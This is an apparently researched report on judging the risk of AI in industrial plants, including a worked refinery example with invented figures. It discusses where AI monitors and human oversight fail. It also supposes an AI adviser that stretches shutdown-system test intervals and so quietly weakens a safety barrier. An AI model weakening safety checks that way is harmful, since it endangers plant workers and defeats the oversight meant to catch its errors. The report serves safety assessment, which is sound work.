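The FDA's plans and the AI Act's rule on substantial modification also apply to changes in the product, so neither covers a change in the plant alone. IEC 61508 is broader, since its reasons for a modification include operating results that fall short of the target and changes in how the plant uses its equipment. The FDA and the EU have separate requirements for monitoring products after sale, but these apply mostly to the manufacturer, who may never learn that the refinery has bought different pumps.

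## What regulators, standards bodies and safety engineers recommend

Advice on AI in industrial plants is mostly expert judgement. Its writers know a great deal about shutdown systems and accidents, but few have tested their recommendations on AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. This rapid adoption is increasing demand for such advice. The experts broadly agree that AI systems will sometimes be wrong, but they disagree about how much of a plant's safety should be allowed to depend on one.

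### The case for keeping AI out of safety decisions

The strictest advice comes from CISA and eight other cyber agencies, which wrote in guidance published in December 2025 that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and that it can hallucinate, or make up a plausible but false answer.

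A broken vibration sensor often shows a flat line or an impossible value. A language model, by contrast, might report a plausible 2.8 mm/s for a pump that has sent no data since Tuesday. Language models also generate text partly at random, so a model that correctly orders a shutdown in a test may not do so when the same readings occur in the plant.

The 3/n rule supports the agencies' position, because a plant would need thousands of trials without a failure before it could trust a language model to shut down a pump, while a simple vibration switch can do so without those trials.

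It is less clear which other systems the agencies mean by "such as". The refinery's pump model predicts wear from vibration data and is not a language model. CISA even uses predictive maintenance of an industrial generator to show how an operator might assess a proposed AI system. A refinery could therefore follow the advice and still install the model that led to the fire, if nobody regarded postponing an inspection as a safety decision. Postponing an inspection should count as a safety decision because the inspection is a barrier.

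The generator example also overlooks the danger that a generator the model rates as healthy will fail. The fictional operator wants 30 days' warning of a failure, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It requires reliable detection, but the only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early.

The agencies offer little evidence for their advice and list only three references: a blog post about industrial networks, a slide presentation on functional safety and an online lesson about language-model settings. BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed to the document. Compliance is voluntary. The advice on language models is sound, but the agencies use "almost certainly" to express their confidence, not a measured probability.

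### One-way data transfer, safe limits and fallback

CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out, so the AI system never needs a standing connection into the plant's network. At the refinery, the plant's database would copy selected vibration readings to a separate server, which logs each transfer, and the model would read them there. The agencies recommend one-way transfer for data passing to the business network. A device called a data diode can enforce this physically, for example with a light source on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other.

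With a data diode, an attacker who took over the model could not use the connection to send commands to the pump. But the advice to wait six weeks reaches the pump through the planner, so a data diode would not have prevented the fire. One-way transfer also means the receiving side cannot confirm that the data arrived. If the transfer stops, the model may continue to use old readings. Each batch should include a timestamp and a serial number, and the model should not rate a pump without recent data.

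CISA also recommends that operators define the limits of safe behaviour and watch for outputs outside them. For a maintenance system, the agencies suggest statistical process control, which flags values far from the usual range. If the refinery's model sets the next inspection 40 days ahead on average, with a standard deviation of 5 days, a common rule would flag anything more than three standard deviations from the average, which is below 25 or above 55 days. This rule would flag a recommendation to wait 300 days, but it would miss the six-week recommendation that led to the fire, because 42 days is close to the average.

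CISA advises operators to decide in advance when to return to a non-AI system, and to cover AI failures in their existing safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. The advice doesn't include thresholds, so each plant has to choose its own. A refinery might suspend a pump-monitoring model if it fails a monthly test with recorded data from a worn bearing, or if more than 5% of the pumps have no current readings. Someone on each shift needs the authority to switch the model off without first asking the manager who bought it.

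### Three ways to justify an AI system

Adelard has similar doubts about AI but reaches a more permissive conclusion. It thinks anyone is very unlikely to gain enough confidence in an AI component on its own, so the operator has to justify the whole system around it. In the UK, the operator must show that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing them further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Adelard describes three claims an operator could make.

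One claim is that the plant can tolerate any failure of the AI. Suppose a model chooses the order in which a technician visits 20 pumps in one morning. If every order is safe, the plant doesn't need to detect a bad one. The operator has to know every possible output to make this claim, so it suits systems with simple outputs or firm physical limits. Adelard warns that an operator will read a model's summary of equipment logs and may act on it, so even a model that only writes summaries may not qualify.

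Another claim is that other components would prevent a hazard the AI could otherwise cause. For the pump, those components include the vibration alarm and a maximum interval between inspections. People can also count if the operator can show they would notice the AI's error in time.

The last claim is that the AI may cause some harm but prevents more. For example, a robot might make mistakes that a human worker wouldn't, but spare the worker a dose of radiation. An operator may need a different claim for each hazard of the same system.

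The claim that the AI prevents more harm depends on what the refinery compares it with. Suppose fixed inspections miss 0.5 failing bearings a year, and the model reduces this to 0.3, including any missed because its advice delayed an inspection. If the remaining barriers fail 1 time in 100, accidents fall from 0.005 to 0.003 a year, which favours the model. But if weekly rounds with a handheld meter would reduce the missed bearings to 0.1 at a reasonable cost, the refinery can't justify the model merely by showing that it beats the old schedule. The refinery also needs to measure the old schedule's performance before installing the model, because it can't do so once the schedule has been replaced.

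Adelard also cautions about spreading a task over many AI systems. Replacing one large vehicle with several small self-driving ones makes each crash less serious, but identical vehicles may all make the same mistake. Small differences in training may not help much, because incomplete requirements or incorrect data would affect every version.

The three claims are based on reasoning about how safety cases work rather than on trials at working plants. They are more useful than a general prohibition because an inspector can use each one to decide what to check. The claim about greater risks is the easiest to misuse, since the company that wants the AI usually also estimates its benefits.

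### Monitors and their limits

An operator who claims that other components will prevent a hazard often relies on automatic monitors. Adelard describes three types:

| Monitor | What it checks | At the refinery | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment monitor | Whether the inputs are of a kind the model can handle | Flags a pump running faster than any pump in the training data | An unfamiliar combination of readings that are each normal |
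| Health monitor | Signs of uncertainty inside the model | Flags a rating with low confidence | A confident mistake |
| Behaviour monitor | Whether the outputs stay within safe limits | Blocks any postponement beyond six weeks | A wrong date within the limit |

An environment monitor is simple to build if the safe conditions are a range of speeds or temperatures. Building one is much harder for a model that detects corrosion in photographs and works only in good light, because software would have to judge whether each photograph is clear enough. Adelard suggests changing the surroundings instead, for example by installing lamps and measuring the light level. A second model could learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but it would depend on the same kind of training data and could have the same gaps. Adelard therefore advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect such inputs.

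Health monitors often use a confidence score, which Adelard says nobody should treat as a probability. Another method tests whether the model's rating is stable. For example, a refinery could add a little random noise to a pump's vibration data 100 times and count how often the rating changes. If it changes 30 times, somebody should inspect the pump. Like a confidence score, this test can miss a kind of wear that the model never learned to recognise.

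A behaviour monitor has to keep the system within conditions that are both safe for the plant and suitable for the AI. Tight limits make this easier but reduce the benefit. For example, a model that could postpone an inspection by only two days would hardly be worth buying.

Sometimes the plant can check each output before using it. An AI system might propose 100 designs for a pipe support, and a conventional program could calculate whether each one will hold. If the program is reliable, the AI can be wrong 99 times and still be useful. The refinery can't check the pump model's predictions this way because no calculation can show for certain that a worn bearing will last six more weeks.

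When a monitor raises an alarm, a person will usually have to take over, so the monitor's usefulness depends on that fallback. Adelard lists safety monitoring for autonomous AI as a subject for further research, so an assessor should ask for test results before counting a monitor as a safeguard.

### AI as a barrier or as an influence on barriers

Oil and gas companies already keep detailed records of their safety barriers, and engineers at the Norwegian energy company Equinor propose including AI in those records. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), starts from the bow-tie diagram, which shows an unwanted event, such as a leak, in the middle, the barriers that prevent it on the left and the barriers that limit the damage on the right.

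An AI system can itself be a barrier, for example if it shuts down equipment during an accident. It can also influence a technical barrier, such as a valve whose condition it monitors, or a safety-critical task, for example by helping operators find the cause when hundreds of alarms sound at once.

The role determines which figure the assessor needs. For an AI system that acts as a barrier, that figure is its probability of failure on demand. If the system influences a task, the assessor needs to know how well people perform the task with and without it. Suppose operators find the cause of an alarm flood 90% of the time on their own, 95% of the time with correct advice and 60% of the time with wrong advice. If the advice is wrong in a share w of cases, their success rate is:

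0.95 × (1 − w) + 0.60 × w

If 5% of the advice is wrong, operators succeed about 93% of the time, so the tool helps. If 20% is wrong, they succeed 88% of the time and would do better without it. The break-even point is about 14%. (These figures are invented.)

In the earlier example where the pump model can suppress the vibration alarm as well as influence the inspection, it affects two barriers. A bow-tie diagram can hide this because it shows the barriers separately. The refinery could list every AI system that affects a barrier in that barrier's record, then search the records for any system that appears in more than one.

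Ringstad and colleagues also want assessors to consider how people use the system and how the company organises the work, because unclear responsibilities can be as dangerous as a poor model. Their paper describes a framework but includes no trial or accident data, and they acknowledge that practical tools still need to be developed. The framework's main attraction is that the plant would discuss AI in reviews it already holds.

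### ISO/IEC standards on AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, similarly classifies AI by its relationship to a safety function. A safety function is an automatic action that keeps equipment safe or brings it to a safe state.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at a refinery |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety function, with automatic decisions | A model decides when to close the cut-off valve |
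| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A model looks for faults in the shutdown system |
| B1 and B2 | A tool for developing the safety-related system | A model helps engineers write the shutdown program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The pump model's mistakes make the shutdown system act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated from it | A model plans deliveries to the canteen |

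The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. A decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might be in Class I, but a large neural network would not.

TR 5469 sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot meaningfully claim that a product complies with it. ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to fill this gap, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still a draft in 2025. If a supplier mentions TS 22440, the buyer should check each part's status in the ISO catalogue and ask which version the supplier used.

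### People, technology and organisation

Technical safeguards can make a system harder to operate. Flehmig and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology compared two designs for the hydrogen loading facility described earlier. They based the safer design partly on TR 5469 and added one component that checks the input data and another that monitors the AI. A conventional analysis would count both components as improvements because they reduce missed warnings. But if the AI predicts danger and its monitor reports a fault, the operators must decide which to believe. If the operators are poorly trained or their procedures are unclear, the added components could increase the risk.

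Flehmig and colleagues reviewed risk standards, textbooks and recent papers and found no formula with an explicit term for such interactions. They propose adding one, called socio-technical alignment (STA), to the definition of risk:

R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, for i = 1 to n

STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means the AI, the operators and the organisation work well together and reduce the risk, while a value above 1 means they increase it. The value depends on how transparent the AI is, how competent the operators are and how good the organisation's training and safety culture are.

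The warning about extra safeguards is valuable, but the formula is hard to use. The multiplication sign stands for an unspecified interaction, and nobody has shown how to measure STA. If an assessor treated STA as a multiplier, its maximum of 2 would be too low, since at the refinery a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 30% makes accidents 3.5 times as frequent. An assessor who lowered the detection rate and also raised STA would count the same problem twice.

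Flehmig and colleagues accept that the traditional equation can include these effects indirectly, and that their case study does not formally validate the new one. The idea works better as a set of questions the assessor can ask about each new monitor: who receives its messages, what that person should do, and what happens if it contradicts the AI. The assessor can then use the answers to change a specific figure, such as the detection rate.

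### Whether guidance relies too much on human oversight

Ringstad and colleagues criticize many proposals for treating people as the last barrier and assuming that human oversight is possible. They don't measure how well oversight works, but the experiments described earlier support their concern, since some groups missed most of the wrong advice.

The complaint is partly fair as a criticism of the nine agencies. CISA lists better safety and reliability as benefits of keeping a human in the loop but cites no measurements. However, it also warns that staff can become too dependent on AI, and that a system in direct control can let a problem escalate before anyone notices. The safe limits and backup systems it recommends would still help if the operator missed the error.

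Adelard considers human approval of all or key decisions the most realistic form of oversight for nuclear sites, but asks whether operators will have the time, experience and knowledge to identify mistakes. Companies may buy AI partly to employ less skilled staff. Yet Adelard expects operators to be able to do the task without the AI, which is difficult if the AI has been doing it for years.

Adelard also divides the handling of an error into stages. Applied to the planner, the main ones look like this:

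| Stage | What the planner needs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect a problem | A visible symptom | "Wait six weeks" looks like any other recommendation |
| Confirm the error | An independent reading | The last handheld reading is two months old |
| Tell someone who can act | A known contact | The reliability engineer is on holiday and has no deputy |
| Stop the harm | Time and authority | The crew has already moved to another site |

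If each of the four stages succeeds 90% of the time once the previous one has succeeded, the planner prevents the harm only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Many oversight plans focus on what appears on the screen, which helps mainly with the first two stages.

Setting the detection rate to zero in the accident-frequency formula shows how much a plant relies on people and automated checks. For the refinery, the result is one accident in 100 years, the same as when the model changes inspection dates without review. Replacing the planner with an automatic shutdown isn't always safer, because unnecessary shutdowns can also put equipment and people at risk.

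The criticism therefore holds for any document that treats a person's presence as a safeguard in itself, but it is weaker against advice that also requires limits that still work when the person is wrong or absent.

### Infrastructure under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives some of this advice legal force. It lists as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as those that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety, such as systems that monitor water pressure. It excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

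The EU AI Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which certain EU laws already require an independent safety assessment. These products include lifts and many medical devices. Railways and aircraft have their own safety laws, so most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to them directly.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed both dates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

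Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them, taking automation bias into account. Operators must keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a plant that has to recheck old decisions, since the heart-risk error described earlier lasted about seven years.

A system's legal class under the Act is a poor measure of its accident risk. The Act's list covers gas supply but not oil refining, so the refinery's pump model may fall outside it even though its advice can lead to a fatal fire. Ringstad and colleagues are right that the Act's categories can't replace an analysis of the plant's barriers. But they go too far in arguing that the Act's idea of risk fits major accidents badly because it concerns threats to human and social values, since the Act explicitly protects health and safety.

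### NIST's profile for critical infrastructure

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing voluntary guidance for all critical infrastructure sectors. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated 7 April, outlines a profile that would adapt NIST's general AI framework to these sectors. Operators could use the profile to choose risk-management practices and to tell suppliers their requirements.

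In their note, Sheh and Stanley want the profile to address fail-safe operation, predictable behaviour and systems that lose performance gradually instead of failing suddenly. Their examples include robots with conventional fail-safe controllers and plant monitors that detect when conditions leave the range in which engineers have verified the AI. They also mention AI with "verifiable performance guarantees", which would be hard to provide for most trained models. The note contains no test methods or acceptable failure rates, and Sheh and Stanley ask industry to send in its problems and examples.

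NIST doesn't appear to have published a draft of the profile since then. In June 2026, its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed only the concept note and stated that the general framework is under revision. NIST (2026) invited operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work, where plants can ask for what the note lacks.

The profile is easy to confuse with another NIST document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which does exist as a draft. NIST published the preliminary version in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It covers cybersecurity, so a refinery that followed it would still have to assess whether wrong advice about a bearing could start a fire.

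## A worked risk assessment of one AI system

A fictional refinery uses an AI adviser that reads pump data and recommends whether to defer each pump's next inspection. This example is new, so its numbers differ from those for the refinery in earlier sections. All the refinery's numbers, including its safety target and costs, are assumptions that a real plant would have to replace.

*Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024) divides work on AI risk into identifying, assessing and mitigating it, both during design and once the system is running. The refinery takes these steps for the current version of the adviser and again after an update.

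### From the inventory entry to the barriers

The inventory record describes an advisory system. It reads bearing vibration and temperature from the plant's database and posts recommendations in the work-order software, where the maintenance planner accepts or refuses them. It can't send commands to any equipment. If the system stops working, the refinery goes back to inspecting every pump on a fixed schedule.

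In the scenario assessed here, as in the opening example, the planner follows a recommendation to defer the inspection of a worn bearing, which then fails and lets hot, flammable liquid escape. Gas detectors should trigger a shutdown system that stops the pump and closes the valve that feeds it. If the shutdown system fails, the liquid catches fire and kills one operator.

Only the planner's check, together with any automated checks, and the shutdown system can prevent the wrong recommendation from leading to the fire. The gas detectors don't use the vibration data, so the assessment initially treats these two protections as independent. A full assessment would also cover missing recommendations and loss of the service, and add their accident frequencies to the one for this scenario.

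| Input | Assumed value | Where the refinery could get a better figure |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations a year | 2,000 | The work-order log |
| Hazardous error rate | 1 in 500 | A trial that compares recommendations with opened bearings |
| Detection rate | 60% | Planted errors |
| Undetected errors that lead to a demand on the shutdown system | 1 in 20 | Records of how fast worn bearings fail |
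| Shutdown system's probability of failure on demand | 1 in 100 | Its test records |
| Target | At most one accident in 1,000 years | The company's risk policy |

The accident-frequency formula from the section on reliability theory multiplies these inputs:

2,000 × 1/500 = 4 hazardous errors a year

4 × 0.4 = 1.6 undetected errors a year

1.6 × 1/20 = 0.08 demands on the shutdown system a year

0.08 × 1/100 = 0.0008 accidents a year, or one in 1,250 years

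The adviser meets the target only narrowly. An error rate of 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 500 would eliminate the margin. By the 3/n rule, the refinery would need 1,500 correct recommendations in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than 1 in 500.

### How the detection rate decides the result

Nobody at the refinery has measured the detection rate, so the assessor tries several values.

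| Assumed detection rate | Undetected errors a year | One accident in about | Meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8 | 710 years | No |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1,000 years | Just |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1,250 years | Yes |
| 80% | 0.8 | 2,500 years | Yes |

The decision depends on whether staff and automated checks catch at least half of the hazardous errors, and the experiments described earlier found catch rates both above and below half. Planting errors would help the refinery estimate its own catch rate, but slowly. At two planted errors a week, it would take about a year to reach 100, and even if the planner caught 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%. It is quicker to change the arrangement so that the decision no longer depends on the catch rate.

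### When the adviser also schedules the shutdown tests

Suppose the refinery likes the adviser and lets it schedule the shutdown system's tests as well. Until now, staff have tested the system every month. Hidden faults arise 0.24 times a year, about once in four years, so the average unavailability is 0.24 × (1/12) / 2 = 0.01, which is the 1 in 100 in the table. After a long run of successful tests, the adviser stretches the interval to ten months. The unavailability rises to 0.24 × (10/12) / 2 = 0.1, so the shutdown system now fails 1 time in 10:

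0.08 × 1/10 = 0.008 accidents a year, or one in 125 years

The adviser is still as accurate about bearings and the planner is still as alert, so a review of either would find nothing wrong. The refinery can't rely on the accident record for a warning either, because the plant needs the shutdown system only about once every 12.5 years. To get back to the target through better checking alone, the refinery would have to detect 95% of the errors.

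The planner's check always depended on the adviser's output, and the shutdown system's condition now does too. The estimate of one accident in 125 years may even be optimistic, because it still assumes that the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. Bad data from one part of the plant could cause the adviser to defer both a pump inspection and the test of the shutdown system that protects that pump. If 10% of the undetected errors coincided with a failed shutdown system for such a reason, the system would fail in about 19% of demands (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1), and there would be one accident in about 66 years.

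### After an update

Now return to the base case, with staff in charge of the monthly tests. The supplier issues an update that doubles the hazardous error rate to 1 in 250. The new mistakes are unfamiliar, so the detection rate falls to 40%:

2,000 × 1/250 × 0.6 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 0.0024 accidents a year, or one in about 417 years

The doubled error rate alone would give one accident in 625 years, and the lower detection rate alone would give one in about 830. Either change would miss the target. A new model version is one of the reassessment triggers listed in the section on deployed systems. Without a reassessment, the refinery's files would still list the risk as one accident in 1,250 years. If the adviser also scheduled the shutdown tests, the risk with the updated version would be one accident in about 42 years.

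### Official limits on tolerable risk

The refinery chose its own target, as companies in this industry usually do. Many of them start from British limits that originated in nuclear power. In his 1986 report on the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE quotes his view that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach to other industries.

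The safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues summarise the limits for one person in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (2018). They point out that the limits are widely accepted but are not law.

| Yearly risk of death to one person | Classification |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Intolerable |
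| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

For accidents that could kill many people, HSE gives only one figure. An accident that kills 50 or more is intolerable if it happens more than once in 5,000 years. Stanley and colleagues use it to work out a target for a single accident scenario at an existing site:

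1. Keep deaths multiplied by frequency constant. Fifty deaths in 5,000 years then correspond to one death in 100 years.
2. Set the broadly acceptable level a hundred times lower, at one death in 10,000 years, as HSE does.
3. Aim for the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, which is one death in 1,000 years.
4. Divide by ten, because the site may have ten such scenarios. The target for each one is one death in 10,000 years.

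For a new site they start from the broadly acceptable level and end at one death in 100,000 years.

The refinery's target, the figure from the third step, is an allowance for the whole site, and the pump adviser alone uses 80% of it. The risk from the adviser is eight times the target of one accident in 10,000 years for a single scenario, and it would still be too high if the planner caught 80% of the errors. Stanley and colleagues allow one accident in 1,000 years only if it would injure someone rather than kill them.

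Their division by ten is a rule of thumb, and they acknowledge that it won't suit every site. A refinery's operators could argue for a larger share if they had three serious scenarios, but it would be much harder to argue that one maintenance program should get most of the allowance. Limits also vary between countries, so a company with sites in several countries can't copy one target to all of them. They can vary within a country too. A table in Water Power Magazine gives 1 in 100,000 a year for existing facilities in the Netherlands and 1 in a million for new ones.

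### Accident frequency and risk to one person

One accident in 1,250 years does not mean that each operator has a 1 in 1,250 chance of dying each year. Stanley and colleagues convert one into the other like this:

risk to one person = deaths per accident × accidents per year / people who share the exposure

If six operators take equal turns near the pumps, each one's risk of death in the base case is 1 × 0.0008 / 6, or about 1 in 7,500 a year. That is well below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers, but the limit covers everything that could kill the person, including the other equipment they work near. For one scenario, Stanley and colleagues suggest a target of 1 in 100,000, and the base case risk is about 13 times that.

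If the refinery doubled the number of operators and halved the time each spent near the pumps, individual risk would fall to 1 in 15,000, but fires would be just as frequent and kill as many people. A plant could therefore lower individual risk without preventing any deaths, which is why it also needs a limit on accident frequency. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* gives an extreme example in which each of ten workers has a 1 in 10 chance of dying each year, so the company should expect one death a year.

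Frequency alone can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. Stanley and colleagues describe an accident that kills six operators and four maintenance technicians. If the site has 30 operators and eight technicians, each operator has a 20% chance of dying in it and each technician a 50% chance. At the refinery, the technicians who inspect doubtful pumps may be the group whose individual risk should be calculated.

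### The duty to reduce risk and the value of preventing a death

In the UK, an operator that meets a target must still reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of sites with major accident hazards, reduces this duty to asking what more the operator could do and why it hasn't done it. Good practice is the minimum whatever the calculated risk, so the refinery couldn't abandon an accepted standard for shutdown tests even if its spreadsheet showed a low risk.

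The gross disproportion test counts money, time and trouble as costs, an idea that dates from the 1949 case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. ONR does not consider whether an operator can afford a measure, so all operators have to meet the same standard regardless of their finances. If the risk is intolerable, the operator has to act almost regardless of cost.

To compare costs with benefits, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. The figure applies to small reductions in risk across many people. If 100,000 people each paid £16.50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would pay £1.65 million in total and prevent one death on average. HSE has since withdrawn the guidance, and the value is old, so a real assessment needs a current figure.

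The old figure illustrates the method. Taking the shutdown tests away from the adviser reduces accidents from 0.008 to 0.0008 a year. Over ten years that prevents 0.072 deaths, worth about £119,000. Going back to monthly tests adds about 11 tests a year at £500 each, or about £54,000 over the ten years. The tests are worth doing even without counting the damage to the refinery that they would prevent.

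When a measure costs more than its benefit, the assessor has to decide what multiple of the benefit is acceptable to spend. HSE's guidance mentions a suggested upper limit of ten. The multiple should be at least one and should rise with the risk, but according to the guidance, nobody has settled how it should rise. Two assessors using the same figures could therefore reach different decisions about whether to buy a sensor.

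The legal test is in dispute. Nail (2025), writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the law. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found that nuclear operators and regulators apply ALARP too cautiously, and the Taskforce wants the government, instead of individual regulators, to define tolerable risk. In March 2026 the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry and to appoint an expert panel on tolerable risk.

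In a consultation that opened on 27 July, ONR (2026) proposed replacing its numerical targets with "risk indicators". Inspectors would not ask for further improvements below certain levels, and the levels would not be targets for operators. ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings at that point and planned to publish the final version by the end of the year. These changes concern nuclear sites, so the refinery can't rely on them.

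### Comparing the possible responses

The refinery could take the shutdown tests away from the adviser, limit its output, add a sensor, use the adviser for fewer pumps, or withdraw it. The table applies each response separately to the two cases that failed. The assumed effects of these responses are as uncertain as the other inputs.

| Response | Assumed effect | If the adviser schedules the tests (one accident in 125 years) | After the update (one in about 417 years) |
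|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test scheduling | The shutdown system again fails 1 time in 100 | One in 1,250 years | No change, because staff already schedule the tests |
| Output limit: no deferral beyond two weeks | Only 1 in 100 undetected errors leads to a demand on the shutdown system | One in 625 years | One in about 2,080 years |
| Second sensor with a fixed vibration rule | Catches half of the errors that the existing checks miss | One in 250 years | One in about 830 years |
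| Narrower use: no advice on unusual bearings | Removes three quarters of the hazardous errors | One in 500 years | One in about 1,670 years |
| Withdrawal | No deferrals on the adviser's advice, and no role in scheduling tests | No accidents from its errors | No accidents from its errors |

Apart from withdrawal, only separate scheduling brings the first case back within the refinery's target, because it removes the cause. The other responses reduce the number of demands on the shutdown system, which still fails 1 time in 10. After the update, separate scheduling has no effect and the output limit works best.

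Withdrawing the adviser also carries risk, because technicians would open more pumps, which exposes them to hot equipment and gives them more chances to refit a seal badly. But the adviser only recommends deferring inspections, so its benefit is mostly saved work. If the refinery couldn't reduce the adviser's risk by other means, it would have a weak case for keeping it.

In the base case, the two-week limit and the exclusion of unusual bearings together reduce accidents by a factor of 20, to one in 25,000 years. At a detection rate of 30%, they reduce accidents to one in about 14,300 years. With both measures, the adviser meets the stricter target of one in 10,000 years at every detection rate in the earlier table. These figures assume that the two measures work independently, so the refinery should check that the limit helps as much with ordinary bearings as with unusual ones.

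Whether the second sensor is worth buying depends on which measures the refinery introduces first. Suppose the sensor costs £30,000 and lasts ten years, and a fire would do £20 million of damage. HSE allows the benefits to include prevented damage to assets as well as prevented deaths. If the sensor is the only measure added to the base case, it prevents 0.004 accidents over its life, a benefit of about £87,000. If the refinery has already introduced the limit and the exclusion, the sensor prevents only 0.0002 accidents, a benefit of about £4,300, which is a seventh of its cost. Each operator's risk with those two measures in place is about 1 in 150,000 a year, near the lower end of the tolerable range, so the refinery could reasonably decide against the sensor and record why.

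With the limit and the exclusion in place, the updated adviser would cause an accident about once every 8,300 years, which misses the stricter target. Adding the sensor would reduce that to about once every 16,700 years and cost a little over twice its benefit.

### The decision and the review date

On these assumptions, the refinery can keep the current version under five conditions:

- The adviser gives no advice on unusual bearings, and the work-order software rejects any deferral beyond two weeks.
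- Maintenance staff schedule the shutdown tests, and the adviser's account has no access to them.
- The refinery does not install the update until it has repeated the assessment, and it adds the second sensor if the error and detection rates turn out as bad as assumed.
- Supervisors plant errors to measure the detection rate.
- If the measured rate is below 30%, the planner stops accepting deferrals until the refinery has repeated the assessment.

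If the responsible manager signs on 2 November 2026, the first review is due on 2 December, followed by reviews on 2 February, 2 May and 2 November 2027. Beside each assumption, the record should show the date and the name of the person who has to replace it with a measurement. Otherwise the assumed 60% may still be in the record in 2030, when readers will take it for a measured figure.

### Who should approve the assessment

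The approval should come from the manager who is responsible for running the pumps and can stop using the adviser. ONR's consultation describes safety cases, the documents that justify a plant's safety, as primarily for operators and their managers' decisions. The UK government wants nuclear operators to own and understand their safety cases, and criticises those that consultancies write to tick boxes for regulators. Both positions concern nuclear sites, but they suit a refinery just as well. The manager should therefore be able to explain where the 60% came from before signing.

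The supplier and the department that bought the adviser should provide evidence but not give the approval, since both want it to succeed. An engineer from outside the project should repeat the calculation and look for missing scenarios. The planner and the operators should also read the draft, because they are the most likely to know that the work-order software has started to move the shutdown tests.

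### Why an AI-drafted hazard list needs independent work

A language model can draft the list of hazards for a risk assessment in minutes. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that even an entirely correct draft can make the final analysis worse.

Siddique describes four ways this could happen. A reviewer will think in the draft's categories, so if it organises the hazards by pump component, the reviewer may never consider test schedules. Checking the listed hazards takes up most of the time that could go to looking for missing ones. A reviewer who does find a new hazard may doubt it because it wasn't in the AI's draft. Managers who see a draft produced in minutes may allow less time for the whole job.

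To show how these effects combine, Siddique assumes that a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. The four effects leave the reviewer with 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of their ability to find what the AI missed:

0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.09

The reviewer therefore finds only about 9% of the missing hazards. If the complete list has 20 hazards, the different ways of working compare like this:

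| Way of working | Share found in Siddique's example | Out of 20 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and one person reviews | 68% | About 14 |
| People do the analysis and the AI only formats and cross-references it | 84% | About 17 |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% | About 18 |
| One person finishes a list, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% | About 18 |

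These percentages are illustrations, as Siddique acknowledges, and nobody has measured the four effects in safety engineering. The comparison is also uneven, because one arrangement has three analysts. With a single analyst, Siddique's formula for separate work gives 84%, less than the 85% that the analyst finds alone. This is impossible if the combined list keeps everything the analyst found. Siddique also states that letting the AI draft first does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of the hazards, but the paper's formula puts that threshold at about 84%.

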